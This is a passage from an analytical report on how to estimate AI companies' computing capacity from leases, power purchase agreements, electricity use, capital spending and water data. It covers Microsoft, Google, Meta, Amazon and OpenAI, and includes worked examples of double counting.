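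OpenAI's computing has at times involved at least three other companies. In June 2023 CNBC reported that Microsoft had agreed to rent computing power from CoreWeave, partly so that OpenAI would have enough. CoreWeave rents many of its own sites, including from Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that agreed to provide about 590 MW for CoreWeave's machines.

Core Scientific's filings show the buildings and about $10 billion of expected revenue from CoreWeave over 12 years. CoreWeave agreed to fund much of the sites' conversion, so part of the building cost is also in CoreWeave's accounts. CoreWeave's filings also list the chips as property, the revenue it expects from customers, and, at the end of 2025, $38.5 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft's payments to CoreWeave can't be separated from its much larger totals for leases and running costs. Microsoft's contracted revenue includes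 the money OpenAI owes it. OpenAI has published its total capacity in gigawatts, without a breakdown by supplier.

No filing traces a particular building's computing capacity from its owner to its final user, so outsiders can't tell how many of the chips in Core Scientific's sites have run OpenAI's work. OpenAI also began renting directly from CoreWeave in 2025, so its work can reach CoreWeave with or without an intermediary.

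The amounts in the next table are invented, but they show what can happen when one 100 MW cluster passes through such a chain.

| Company | Capex | Contracted revenue | Capacity it might announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | $1.2 billion for the building | $2.2 billion of rent over 12 years | 100 MW |
| Specialist cloud | $3.0 billion for servers | $5.5 billion over 5 years | 100 MW |
| Hyperscaler | None | $6.3 billion over 5 years | 100 MW |
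| AI developer | None | None from this contract | 100 MW |

The cluster cost $4.2 billion, but the three suppliers report a total of $14 billion in contracted revenue from it. Their revenues overlap because the developer's payment to the hyperscaler funds the hyperscaler's payment to the specialist, which in turn funds the specialist's rent to the landlord. The four announcements of this one cluster add up to 400 MW. An analyst can safely add up only the capex figures, since each company paid for a different part. Even the capex total could count the building twice if the landlord sold it to another company in the group after completion, because the buyer might record the purchase as capex.

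### Counting each chip once

The simplest way to avoid double counting is to choose a date and assign every installed chip to the company that operates it. Guarantees, future leases and contracts to use the chips then add nothing to the total. The alternative is to assign each chip to the last customer in the chain, the one whose workloads run on it.

Suppose Microsoft operates 200,000 chips, of which OpenAI uses 90,000. CoreWeave operates another 100,000, renting 60,000 to Microsoft and 25,000 directly to OpenAI. Microsoft passes 40,000 of its rented chips on to OpenAI. The table shows these chips in thousands and includes each cloud's smaller customers in that cloud's row.

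| Company | By operator | By user | Everything it operates or rents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 200 | 130 | 260 |
| CoreWeave | 100 | 15 | 100 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 155 | 155 |
| Total | 300 | 300 | 515 |

Counting by operator and counting by user both give the correct total of 300,000, but Microsoft has the most by operator and OpenAI has the most by user. Adding up the computing that each company could truthfully call its own gives a total 72% too high.

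Epoch AI estimates from OpenAI's disclosed power that the company had access to roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI rented nearly all of them, so its count by operator would be close to zero. Adding those 1.7 million to the hyperscalers' holdings would count many of them twice.

Counting by operator matches the electricity reports, which also follow operational control, and it suits an inspector who has to find the machines. Counting by user is better for judging who could train a large model, but it requires cloud companies to reveal what each customer rents. Counting by owner usually gives the same result as counting by operator. The results differ when a financing vehicle owns the chips, as in xAI's plan, so an estimate that combines ownership records with electricity data could count the same chips twice, once for the vehicle and once for its tenant.

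## What a power purchase agreement does and does not show

A power purchase agreement, or PPA, is a contract to buy a power plant's output, or to settle its price, often for 10 to 25 years. Hyperscalers sign many PPAs before the plants are built, so the contracts could be an early sign of new data centers, like leases that haven't begun. But the gigawatts in a PPA announcement are the capacity of the power plant, which may be in a different country from the buyer's computers.

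### How power and money flow

The main types of contract differ in whether the plant's electricity can reach the buyer at all.

| Type | Where the electricity goes | Who pays whom | Clue to the computers' location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical PPA | Onto the grid, where the buyer takes ownership of it at an agreed point | The buyer pays the plant an agreed price | Usually the regional grid |
| Virtual PPA | To the plant's local power market | Buyer and plant settle the gap between an agreed price and the market price | Often none |
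| Utility green tariff | To a utility, which supplies the buyer | The buyer pays the utility a special rate | The utility's territory |
| Supply from a plant beside the data center | Straight to the data center | The buyer pays the plant | The site itself |

A regional grid can be very large. PJM, which appears in many hyperscaler contracts, covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois.

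A virtual PPA swaps a changing price for a fixed one. Suppose a hyperscaler agrees on $40 per MWh with a wind farm that generates 100,000 MWh a year. If the market price averages $30, the farm earns $3 million from the market and the hyperscaler pays it another $1 million. If the market price averages $55, the farm earns $5.5 million and pays the hyperscaler $1.5 million. The farm ends up with $4 million either way, which helps it borrow the money to build. The hyperscaler gets the farm's energy certificates, and its data centers keep buying electricity from their usual suppliers.

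Under a green tariff in Nevada, the utility NV Energy will buy 115 MW from a geothermal plant that Fervo is building and resell the power to Google. State regulators approved the arrangement in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Physical and virtual PPAs together make up 90% of the Google portfolio that S&P Global tracks. The analysis doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't show how much of that electricity goes to grids that serve Google's data centers.

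Engineers call supply from an adjacent plant "behind the meter" because the electricity never passes through the meter between the site and the grid. It is the only type of supply whose contract ties the power to a particular group of buildings.

### From contracted gigawatts to megawatt-hours

Announcements give a plant's nameplate capacity, the most it can generate at once. Its capacity factor is its actual yearly output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. The conversion is:

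Yearly output = nameplate capacity × 8,760 hours × capacity factor

*A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*, by Microsoft executives Nakagawa and Walsh, puts the company's renewable contracts since 2020 at 40 GW, across more than 400 contracts in 26 countries. Assuming a capacity factor of 30% for a mixture of wind and solar, 40 GW would generate about 105 TWh a year, compared with 88 TWh at 25% and 123 TWh at 35%. Microsoft equates the 40 GW with the needs of about 10 million American homes. At the household use Google assumes, those homes would need an average of 12.5 GW, or 31% of 40 GW, which supports the 30% assumption.

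Microsoft used 37.0 TWh in its latest reporting year, an average load of 4.2 GW. Its contracted capacity is therefore about 9.5 times its average load. A factor of 3.3 comes from the hours when wind and solar farms run below full power, and the remaining factor of 2.8 comes from Microsoft contracting for more energy than it uses now.

Only 19 GW of the 40 GW is online, and Microsoft expects the rest over the next five years. At a 30% capacity factor, the 19 GW would generate 50 TWh a year. Microsoft counted less than that in its accounts. Contracted projects supplied more than 90% of the renewable energy behind its 100% renewable energy claim, or at least 33 TWh. Some of the 19 GW probably started up too late to count for a full year, and the capacity factor may also be lower than 30%.

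The table makes the same conversion for all four companies.

| Company | Contracted clean capacity | Yearly output at 30% | Latest electricity use | Contracted capacity ÷ average load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nearly 42 GW | 110 TWh | Not published | Unknown |
| Microsoft | About 40 GW | 105 TWh | 37.0 TWh | 9.5 |
| Google | Nearly 35 GW | 92 TWh | 43.6 TWh | 7.0 |
| Meta | More than 30 GW | 79 TWh | 24.9 TWh | 10.6 |

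Google uses the most electricity of the three companies that can be compared but has less contracted capacity than Microsoft, so ranking the companies by contracted gigawatts would misorder their electricity use. Treating those gigawatts as data center capacity would overstate the companies' loads by a factor of seven or more.

For Amazon, an estimate of data center capacity can substitute for the missing electricity total. S&P Global's *Amazon delivers on green commitments, but emissions rise amid the AI boom* (2026) estimates that the data centers Amazon has built for itself had more than 7.2 GW of computing capacity in early 2026, about a sixth of its contracted solar and wind capacity. The estimate excludes data centers Amazon leases.

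The same analysis shows that Amazon's power contracts are a poor guide to where its computers are. The United States has about 86% of Amazon's self-built computing capacity but only 60% of the 35 GW of contracted solar and wind that S&P Global has traced to particular projects. That is 3.4 GW of contracts per gigawatt of computing in the United States and about 14 GW per gigawatt elsewhere. Spain alone has more than 3.9 GW of the contracts. An analyst who used the contracts to locate Amazon's data centers would place far too many in Europe.

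#### Why the totals disagree

Meta's total differs between documents. Trellis' *Why Meta is betting on long-duration storage and ‘space solar’* gives more than 30 GW, of which nearly 12 GW is online. But in September 2025 Meta (2025) described almost 29 GW as already brought online, and Meta's *2025 Responsible Business Practices Report* (2025) refers to more than 15 GW of wind and solar projects. The 29 GW figure almost certainly includes plants that weren't running yet, because 29 GW of working plants would generate about 76 TWh a year at a 30% capacity factor, four times what Meta used in 2024.

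The conversion understates the output of nuclear plants, which run nearly all the time. At a capacity factor of 90%, one gigawatt of nuclear power generates as much in a year as three gigawatts of wind and solar at 30%. Meta has committed to about 7.7 GW of nuclear power. If that is part of its 30 GW, the whole portfolio would generate about 119 TWh a year, roughly 50% more than the table shows. If it is additional, the total would be higher. The conversion overstates the output of batteries, which have a capacity in gigawatts but generate no electricity.

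A solar farm can have two capacity ratings, one for the direct current (DC) its panels produce and one for the alternating current (AC) it sends to the grid. Meta's Mowata project in Louisiana is rated at 172 MW DC and 150 MW AC, according to REGlobal's *Headwater Energy and Meta ink 125 MW solar PPA in US*. A capacity factor of 30% based on the AC rating would be 26% based on the DC rating.

Counts of a single year's contracts differ by even more. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the company's 2025 purchases at more than 12 GW, and Trellis credits Amazon and Meta with slightly more than 10 GW each. Those three companies total over 32 GW, without Microsoft. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue to dominate corporate renewables contracts in 2025* (2026) counts 16.8 GW for all four. It covers only renewables, but the three companies' large nuclear deals that year explain less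 than 4 GW of the gap. Contracts that the companies never announced individually may explain some of the rest.

### Which contracts locate computers

The named deals below run roughly from the most to the least useful for finding data centers.

| Buyer and seller | Capacity | Where the power is meant to go |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Vistra, Comanche Peak | Up to 1,200 MW | A planned campus beside the plant in Texas |
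| Amazon and Talen, Susquehanna | 1,920 MW | A campus beside the plant, or other sites in Pennsylvania |
| Google and NextEra, Duane Arnold | 615 MW | Google's operations in Iowa |
| Meta and Vistra, three plants | 2,609 MW | The PJM grid |
| Google and Constellation, 11 reactors | 890 MW | The PJM grid |
| Microsoft and Constellation, Crane | 835 MW | The PJM grid |
| Microsoft and Brookfield | More than 10,500 MW | Grids in the United States and Europe |

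In early 2024 Amazon acquired a data center campus beside Talen Energy's 2.5 GW Susquehanna nuclear plant. It originally planned to draw power directly from the plant, an arrangement called behind-the-meter supply. Federal regulators rejected this because of concerns about the effect on other customers. Electricity that goes straight to one buyer is no longer available to the rest of the grid, and a buyer that avoids the grid may also avoid helping to pay for it.

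E&E News' *Amazon and Talen Energy expand nuclear power supply deal* describes the replacement as a more standard PPA. Talen Energy (2025) announced it on 11 June 2025. Talen sells the plant's power through the grid, the local utility delivers it, and Amazon can use it at the adjacent campus or elsewhere in Pennsylvania. The contract runs to 2042, and deliveries increase in steps to reach 1,920 MW no later than 2032, so that figure is a poor estimate of what Amazon's computers there draw now.

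Without knowing the price, an outsider can't use the contract's value to work out how fast deliveries will grow. Cozen O'Connor (2025), a law firm that advised Talen, puts the value at about $18 billion over 17 years. That would pay for an average of about 1,730 MW over the whole period at $70 per MWh, but only 1,340 MW at $90.

Of the agreements in the table, Amazon's February 2026 agreement at Comanche Peak best shows where the power will be used. It provides up to 1.2 GW behind the meter for 20 years and names the campus it will supply, Project Spectrum. However, the 1.2 GW is a maximum, and Amazon has not yet built the campus.

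Google's 25-year contract with NextEra depends on the restart of the Duane Arnold nuclear plant near Cedar Rapids. NextEra plans to restart the plant in 2029. Google links the power to its growing operations in Iowa, which narrows the location of its use to one state.

Microsoft's contract for the Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, is vaguer, although it too covers a single reactor. Constellation Energy will restart the reactor and sell Microsoft the output for 20 years. At a capacity factor of 90%, Crane would average 750 MW, more than twice the load of Boydton, Virginia, the place that uses the most electricity in Microsoft's table of owned data centers. The power must therefore be for several places, or for data centers that are missing from the table or not yet open.

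Press coverage can blur such contracts together. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* gives 2.25 GW "with backing from Microsoft and Google". Crane and Duane Arnold account for 1.45 GW of that, and the third reactor for the remaining 0.8 GW.

Patel (2026), in *Google Deal Backs 890 MW of Constellation Nuclear Uprates*, reports that Google's October 2026 contract covers 890 MW of added output at 11 Constellation reactors. That is an average of about 81 MW per reactor, and the reactors' locations don't link the power to a particular data center. Amazon signed a similar 20-year contract within days of Google. Walton (2026), in *Constellation, Google strike 890-MW nuclear deal in PJM*, puts the total for the two contracts at almost 1.1 GW, which leaves about 200 MW for Amazon.

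#### Meta's 6.6 GW of nuclear power

Meta (2026) announced deals with three companies in January for "up to 6.6 GW" by 2035. About 40% of that would come from existing plants, including planned increases in their output. Nuclear Newswire's *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026) lists 2,176 MW from two Vistra plants in Ohio and 433 MW from increasing output at those plants and one in Pennsylvania. The other 4.0 GW would come from new types of reactor: up to 2.8 GW from TerraPower and up to 1.2 GW from Oklo.

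Meta is helping to fund two of these new reactors, both TerraPower units, which have a combined capacity of up to 690 MW and could deliver power as early as 2032. It has only acquired rights to the energy from up to six more. Both arrangements count equally toward the 6.6 GW, although a right to buy power is much weaker evidence of future demand than an obligation to pay for it.

The existing plants already supply customers in the region, so Meta's contract with Vistra can keep them open but adds no generation beyond the 433 MW of increases. An analyst can't treat the 2,176 MW as supply for new computers without knowing what Meta's data centers in the region already use.

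Meta names its Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, as one of the places the deals will support. The drop in electricity use at its New Albany site in 2024 therefore wasn't a sign that Meta was giving up on the area. But the power goes to the grids that serve Meta's operations in general, and Meta doesn't specify Prometheus's share in the announcement.

#### Framework agreements and small solar farms

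Microsoft's agreement with the renewable energy company Brookfield accounts for about a quarter of Microsoft's contracted clean capacity, but it is almost no help in locating computers. It covers wind, solar and other plants that Brookfield will deliver between 2026 and 2030. S&P Global's *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026) notes the lack of visibility into the deal and names only one plant, the 97 MW Hawks Nest hydroelectric station in West Virginia, which is less than 1% of the deal's capacity. Nakagawa and Walsh call the agreement a "demand signal". That seems accurate, because it lets Brookfield raise money and hire engineers before anyone has chosen most of the sites.

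Google's hydropower framework with Brookfield is more specific. It allows for up to 3 GW, and a first contract names two Pennsylvania plants with a combined capacity of 670 MW. By contrast, Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) describes agreements for up to 1.5 GW of small solar projects in about 100 communities across 20 states. The addresses of these projects are public or soon will be, but they don't show where Microsoft's data centers are.

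### Gas plants and ordinary utility service

Tallies of power purchase agreements mostly cover clean energy, because clean energy contracts are the ones that companies announce and count toward their climate goals. The tallies leave out gas plants and the electricity that data centers buy from local utilities at ordinary rates, which together provide most of the supply for some of the largest new sites.

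A tally of clean energy can leave out gas plants built for a data center, and Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is the clearest case. *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus* (Blum, 2026) reports that Meta will pay for ten gas plants with a combined capacity of 7.5 GW, at an estimated cost of nearly $11 billion, and the utility Entergy will supply the power. Meta also agreed to help fund up to 2.5 GW of renewable energy and batteries. The tally would include some or all of this 2.5 GW but none of the gas capacity.

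The gas figure is much closer to the size of the data center. Hyperion could eventually draw up to 5 GW, and Meta is paying for 1.5 GW of gas capacity per gigawatt of that load. By comparison, it has contracted more than 10 GW of clean capacity per gigawatt of Meta's current average load. Some excess capacity is normal because a utility needs spare plants for repairs and breakdowns. A steady 5 GW load would use 43.8 TWh a year, about as much as all of Google used in 2025.

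Outsiders know about the gas plants largely because Entergy needs permission to build them. State regulators keep a docket for each case, a public file of applications, evidence and decisions. Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three of Hyperion's plants in 2025, and the other seven still needed its approval when Meta and Entergy announced them in March 2026. A docket can show a plant's location, capacity, cost and timetable, and who will pay if the customer leaves. But utilities may keep the customer's name or expected load confidential, and the applicant for a leased data center may be the landlord.

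Gas turbines at or near a data center may not need a utility, but they do need air pollution permits. These permits generally list the equipment and its maximum output or fuel use, so they are a good way to estimate the most a site could generate. In March 2026 three senators asked Meta what type of turbines it plans to use in gas plants for two of its data center projects, Socrates in Ohio (400 MW) and one in El Paso, Texas (up to 1 GW). Their letter is on the website of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026). Together, the gas plants could generate half of Meta's average load in 2025.

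Companies choose gas partly for speed. Blair Swedeen, Meta's head of net zero, told Trellis that the wait for a grid connection can be four to seven years. Google has found another way to avoid that wait. In the first half of 2026 it acquired the data center and energy development business of Intersect Power, paying $4.75 billion in cash and taking on debt, and it can now develop sites that combine data centers with their own generation. A company that owns the power plant does not need a PPA, so future PPA tallies could omit these sites even when their energy is clean.

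### Delays, cancellations and speculative requests

Contracted plants often open late. Clancy reports that Meta's executives blame long waits for grid connections and permits for stalling clean energy projects. Microsoft needs its suppliers to bring plants online faster. About 19 GW of its contracted capacity came online from 2020 through 2025, roughly 3.2 GW a year. Bringing the other 21 GW online in five years would take 4.2 GW a year, about a third more.

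Even an existing plant like Crane needs many steps to restart. In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the transfer to Crane of 760 MW of grid connection rights from another plant in Philadelphia (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission finished its environmental review in September and found no significant impact (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation aims to have the reactor generating before the end of 2027 (Acharya, *Three Mile Island restart closes in on NRC approval*, 2026). A delay wouldn't necessarily hold back computing, because Microsoft's data centers could still run on other power from the grid.

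Contracts for new technology are even less certain. More than 5 GW of Amazon's 8.2 GW of nuclear capacity would come from small reactors that X-energy has yet to build. Microsoft signed a contract for 50 MW of fusion power in 2023, before anyone had built a commercial fusion plant, and the developer is aiming for 2028. Meta has a deal for up to 1 GW of solar energy that satellites would beam to Earth, a technology that Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks to Power Data Centers With Energy Beamed From Space* (2026) describes as still hypothetical. A database that adds up gigawatts may give this deal nearly as much weight as Amazon's contract at Comanche Peak.

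Cancellations are hard to track from the companies' totals. Microsoft's 40 GW is a running count since 2020, with no list of contracts that ended early. At Susquehanna, regulators blocked the behind-the-meter plan, but a larger deal for 1,920 MW replaced it. An analyst who included both would count the same reactors twice, and one who removed the project after the first plan failed would miss the 1,920 MW.

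Requests for grid connections are weaker evidence than signed contracts, because a developer that wants power quickly can apply to several utilities for the same project. If a company plans one 500 MW data center and applies in four places, the utilities' queues add up to 2,000 MW, four times what the company plans to build. Three of the requests will lapse, but until then each utility may include the request it received in its demand forecast.

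A customer's willingness to pay helps to separate real projects from speculative ones. Meta's promise to pay for power plants and the construction under way at Hyperion are both strong evidence that it intends to use the site. But the contracts last 15 years, and the plants could run for longer. Critics told Fortune that other customers might have to cover the cost if Meta needs less power after they end. Plans can also grow. An estimate based on the three plants that regulators approved in 2025 would have missed seven of the ten.

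### Growth plans, climate claims and price hedging

It is reasonable to treat PPAs as a sign of a company's plans, because they commit it to large payments over decades and it has reason to sign them before it needs the power. Meta says it works with utilities and power providers to plan for its energy needs years before data centers open. Google contracted 12 GW in 2025, more than in the previous two years combined, and its electricity use rose 37% that year.

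Microsoft's totals fit this interpretation. If its electricity use kept growing by 24% a year, it would reach about 108 TWh in the year to June 2030, close to the 105 TWh its renewable contracts would generate once all the plants are running. The match depends on the assumed growth rate and capacity factor, but it suggests that the company is buying for the demand it expects.

A company can buy more clean energy without planning to add computers. For example, Microsoft would need about 2.5 GW of wind and solar, at a capacity factor of 30%, to replace the at least 6.6 TWh of spot certificates it stopped using, even if it installed no more servers.

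Google's goal of matching its electricity use with carbon-free power hour by hour has a similar effect. Its 2025 contracts would generate about 32 TWh a year at a 30% capacity factor, while its electricity use rose by 11.8 TWh that year. But about 35% of its existing consumption, or 15 TWh, isn't matched by carbon-free power in the same hour. Closing that gap could take about half of the new contracts' output, and more in practice, because some of that output would come at the wrong time of day.

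Price is another motive. S&P Global notes that PPAs, which often last 15 to 20 years, can lock in electricity costs. In the wind farm example, the hyperscaler receives $1.5 million when the market price is high, which is when power for its data centers is also likely to cost more. A company that expects prices to rise could sign such a contract for electricity it already uses. The hedge works best if the wind farm and the data centers face similar prices, so a contract on the same grid as a company's data centers may reflect hedging as well as new demand there.

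Climate and price motives influence how much wind and solar power companies contract for, so the size of those portfolios is weaker evidence of how much power they expect to need than behind-the-meter supply or a dedicated gas plant. Meta has little climate reason to pay for 7.5 GW of gas, so the most plausible explanation is that it expects to need the power. When a company signs a virtual PPA in a country where it has few data centers, accounting is the more likely motive.

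A fall in clean energy contracts would be just as hard to interpret. *Meta drops major climate pledge after a decade of membership* (Cawley, 2026) reports that Meta left the pledge in July 2026 but said it was still committed to renewable energy. Meta is also reconsidering its 2030 net-zero target. If Meta now signs fewer PPAs and relies more on gas, its contracted clean capacity could level off while its data centers use more electricity than ever.

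## From megawatt-hours and dollars to AI chips

An analyst can convert either a company's electricity use or its capital spending into an estimated number of accelerators. Google's increase in electricity use in 2025 implies about 1.3 GW of new AI equipment, and its capital spending that year implies about 1.7 GW. Timing can explain the gap. Both estimates depend on the share of electricity or spending that went to AI, which Google doesn't publish.

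### The electricity route

The conversion from electricity is:

Accelerators = yearly MWh ÷ 8,760 ÷ PUE × AI share ÷ average power per accelerator

Google used 11.8 TWh more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, nearly all of it in data centers. Dividing by 8,760 hours gives 1,347 MW of extra average load, and dividing that by Google's PUE of 1.09 leaves 1,236 MW for computing equipment. If 75% of this went to AI equipment, that would be 927 MW, enough to run about 770,000 accelerators at an average of 1,207 W each.

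#### Power per accelerator

An accelerator needs ordinary processors, memory and network switches around it, and they use power too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives these figures for equipment running near its maximum:

| Accelerator | Chip alone | With its share of other computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 W | 1,472 W |
| Nvidia B200 | 1,200 W | 2,080 W |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 W | 2,258 W |
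| Google TPUv7 | 960 W | About 1,700 W |

The H100 figure comes from CoreWeave, which added 197,000 GPUs and 290 MW of capacity in 2024. The others are estimates from chip and server specifications.

The formula should use the right-hand column. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips need more than 10 GW, or about 670 W per H100-equivalent. That is close to the power of an H100 alone, and Epoch AI confirms that its power figures leave out everything around the chip. Dividing a company's computing load by 670 W would therefore more than double the estimated number of H100s.

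Converting a yearly electricity total into a number of chips also requires their average power, which is lower than the maximum. In a cost model of a 1 GW data center, Epoch AI assumes that AI equipment draws 71% of its maximum power on average, the mean of four outside estimates. For a TPUv7 with a maximum of 1,700 W, this gives the 1,207 W used in the example.

The PUE should be a yearly average for the same reason. Epoch AI uses a PUE of 1.4 to calculate an AI data center's peak power demand, because cooling and power losses are larger at the peak. That figure is useful for sizing a grid connection, but applying it to a year's electricity use would understate the number of chips.

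#### The AI share

Google's report on 2024, which BioTerra (2025) quotes, attributes part of the growth in electricity use to Search, YouTube and the cloud business. AI therefore probably accounts for only part of the increase, although AI's electricity use could have grown by more than Google's total did if the company switched off enough ordinary servers.

Google's earlier growth gives a rough lower figure for AI's share of the increase. The company's electricity use rose about 19% a year from 2019 to 2023, mostly before the generative AI boom. Growth at that rate would have added about 6 TWh in 2025, leaving about half of the actual increase for AI. The 75% in the example is the midpoint between 50% and 100%, and no measurement supports it.

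#### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their example values. The PUE of 1.14 is Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for AI data centers.

| Input | Value in the example | Range | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | 75% | 50% to 100% | 510,000 to 1,020,000 |
| Maximum power per accelerator | 1,700 W | 2,258 W to 1,472 W | 580,000 to 890,000 |
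| Average draw as a share of maximum | 71% | 100% to 71% | 550,000 to 770,000 |
| PUE | 1.09 | 1.14 to 1.09 | 730,000 to 770,000 |

The AI share causes the most error, a factor of two. PUE has little effect, although it is the only one of these inputs that Google publishes. Dividing Google's entire electricity total by PUE removes slightly too much, because the total already excludes overhead at leased data centers, but this changes the result by about 1%. The estimate ranges from 260,000 accelerators with every input at its least favorable value to 1.2 million with every input at its most favorable.

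Even that range may not contain the true number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google received roughly 2 million TPUs in 2025. If they were all TPUv7s, they would draw an average of 2.4 GW, about twice the computing load Google added. Some were probably not yet running, and many must have been smaller, older designs, because Epoch AI puts the combined computing power of all Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents. Google received about 4 million TPUs in 2024 and 2025 alone, so the average TPU had no more computing power than about one H100, while a TPUv7 has as much as 2.3 H100s.

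The 770,000 accelerators are therefore better understood as about 1.3 GW of AI equipment, measured at maximum power. Its computing power would be about 0.9 million H100-equivalents if the chips were all H100s and 1.8 million if they were all TPUv7s. The type of chip matters as much as the AI share when estimating computing power.

### The dollar route

The conversion from capital spending is:

New AI capacity = capex × share spent on AI equipment ÷ cost of AI equipment per gigawatt

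Dividing by the cost per accelerator instead gives a number of chips.

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion in 2025, about 60% of it on servers. That share seems typical. Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* divides about $716 billion of industry spending into $430 billion (also 60%) for computing hardware, $72 billion for networking and $214 billion for buildings and power.

If 75% of Alphabet's server spending went to AI, the company spent about $41 billion on AI servers. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's GB200 systems, including networking, at less than $50,000 per GPU. At $50,000 each, Alphabet could buy about 820,000 GPUs, which would need 1.7 GW at maximum power. That works out to $24 billion per gigawatt.

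Suppliers' sales provide a lower limit for the AI share of Alphabet's server spending. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's roughly $200 billion in 2025 data center revenue to Google, or about $18 billion. Google also spent $12 billion to $13 billion on TPU chips, judging by disclosures from Broadcom, which helps design and supply them. Together these purchases total about $30 billion, or 56% of Alphabet's server spending. The true share should be higher because the TPU figure leaves out the servers around the chips. Shares of 56% and 100% give 1.3 GW and 2.3 GW, respectively.

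Dividing spending by the cost per accelerator is less reliable than dividing it by the cost per gigawatt, which may vary much less between chip types. Google pays about $6,000 per TPU chip, an eighth of the GB200 figure, because the TPU price excludes servers and networking and many of the chips are smaller. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUv7s in late 2025 and early 2026, and Broadcom expected to deliver 1 GW to Anthropic in 2026. If the orders cover that gigawatt, TPU equipment costs nearly as much per gigawatt as Nvidia's.

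An analyst can also divide capex by the cost of a whole data center. According to figures from the research firm Bernstein in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the chip manufacturer earns $1.1 billion in revenue per gigawatt from a GB200 data center. That is 2.5% to 3% of the total cost, which implies a total of $37 billion to $44 billion per gigawatt. If 75% of Alphabet's entire capex went to AI data centers, it would pay for 1.6 to 1.9 GW at that cost. This is close to the 1.7 GW estimated from server spending, but the check is weak because both calculations use the same capex and assumed AI share.

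### Comparing the two answers

The estimate from capital spending is 1.7 GW for Google, about 30% more than the 1.3 GW estimated from electricity use. The two estimates cover different periods. A year's electricity use reflects the average amount of equipment running that year, so the increase from 2024 to 2025 mostly comes from equipment that Google switched on between mid-2024 and mid-2025. Alphabet's 2025 capital spending includes equipment that started running later, some of it in 2026.

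Averaging Alphabet's capex for 2024 and 2025 gives about $72 billion for the year to mid-2025. The same formula converts that to 1.3 GW, the same as the electricity estimate. If equipment starts running six months after Alphabet pays for it, the relevant capex is the $52.5 billion from calendar 2024, which gives 1.0 GW.

The match between the electricity and capex estimates is weak evidence about the AI share. If the true share were 50% on both routes, electricity would imply 0.9 GW and capex 0.7 to 0.9 GW, which would still roughly agree. The comparison is a better test of the cost and power figures. If AI equipment cost $50 billion per gigawatt instead of $24 billion, for example, the capex estimate would be about half the electricity estimate.

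The electricity increase is also net of retired servers. If Google switched off 200 MW of old servers and switched on 1,436 MW of new ones, its computing load would rise by 1,236 MW. Capex would cover all the new machines, so the estimate based on capex should be higher than the one based on electricity when a company is replacing a lot of equipment.

### Why spending grew faster than electricity

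In their latest reporting years, Google, Meta and Microsoft increased electricity use by 24% to 37% and capex by 58% to 84%. Capex grew faster partly because it pays for additions, while electricity runs everything the company already has. But the additions have also become large relative to that existing base. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts the four hyperscalers' combined capex at just under $305 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly twice the $155 billion they spent in all of 2023. That half-year accounts for about a sixth of all their capex to date.

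**Equipment not yet running** widens the gap. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that suppliers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If chips take three months to start running, about 16 million were in use and 20% were still waiting to start. If they take six months, about 12 million were in use and 40% were waiting. When sales are growing fast, even a short delay can mean that a large share of the chips sold aren't running yet.

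**Higher prices**, such as the memory costs Microsoft reported, raise capex without adding load.

Leases can make capex grow faster or slower than electricity use. A finance lease can raise Microsoft's capex long before the building is full of servers, while a building on an operating lease adds electricity use without adding capex. When Meta rents computing from a cloud company, the capex for the chips and the electricity they use should appear in other companies' accounts.

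Computing power grew faster than electricity use or capital spending mainly because of efficiency gains. According to Google's report on 2024, its data centers delivered more than six times as much computing per unit of electricity as five years earlier, an average gain of about 43% a year. If that rate continued in 2025, when Google's electricity use rose 37%, its computing would have nearly doubled. This estimate covers all of Google's computing, and its AI computing may have grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 while hyperscalers' capital spending grew by 70%.

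Capital spending grows faster than electricity use when a company replaces old chips with better ones. If it swaps a room of old servers for new ones that use the same power, it pays for all the new machines, but its electricity use hardly changes. If it puts the new servers in a new building instead, its electricity use rises with its spending.

### Rebuilding Amazon's total from its water use

Amazon doesn't publish its total electricity use, but two of its water figures seem to reveal it. Its data centers withdrew 9.4 billion liters (2.5 billion gallons) of water in 2025, and they averaged 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour:

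9.4 billion liters ÷ 0.12 liters per kWh = 78 billion kWh, or 78 TWh

Starting from the rounded gallon figure gives 79 TWh. Either way, the average load is about 9 GW.

This would be only the electricity that reaches Amazon's computing equipment, because Amazon's *Water Positive Methodology* (2026) defines the ratio per kilowatt-hour of "IT load". Quartz and Latitude Media instead describe it as water per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Multiplying by Amazon's PUE of 1.14 gives 89 TWh in total, or 10.2 GW, about twice Google's.

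Amazon is unlikely to have averaged 9 GW in 2025. S&P Global puts the computing capacity of its self-built data centers at just over 7.2 GW in early 2026. Quartz reports that colocation sites supplied about a fifth of Amazon's computing in 2024. If they still did in early 2026, Amazon's total capacity was about 9 GW. To average that much in 2025, Amazon would have had to run all of this equipment at full power all year, including machines it had not yet installed.

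#### Whether the two water figures match

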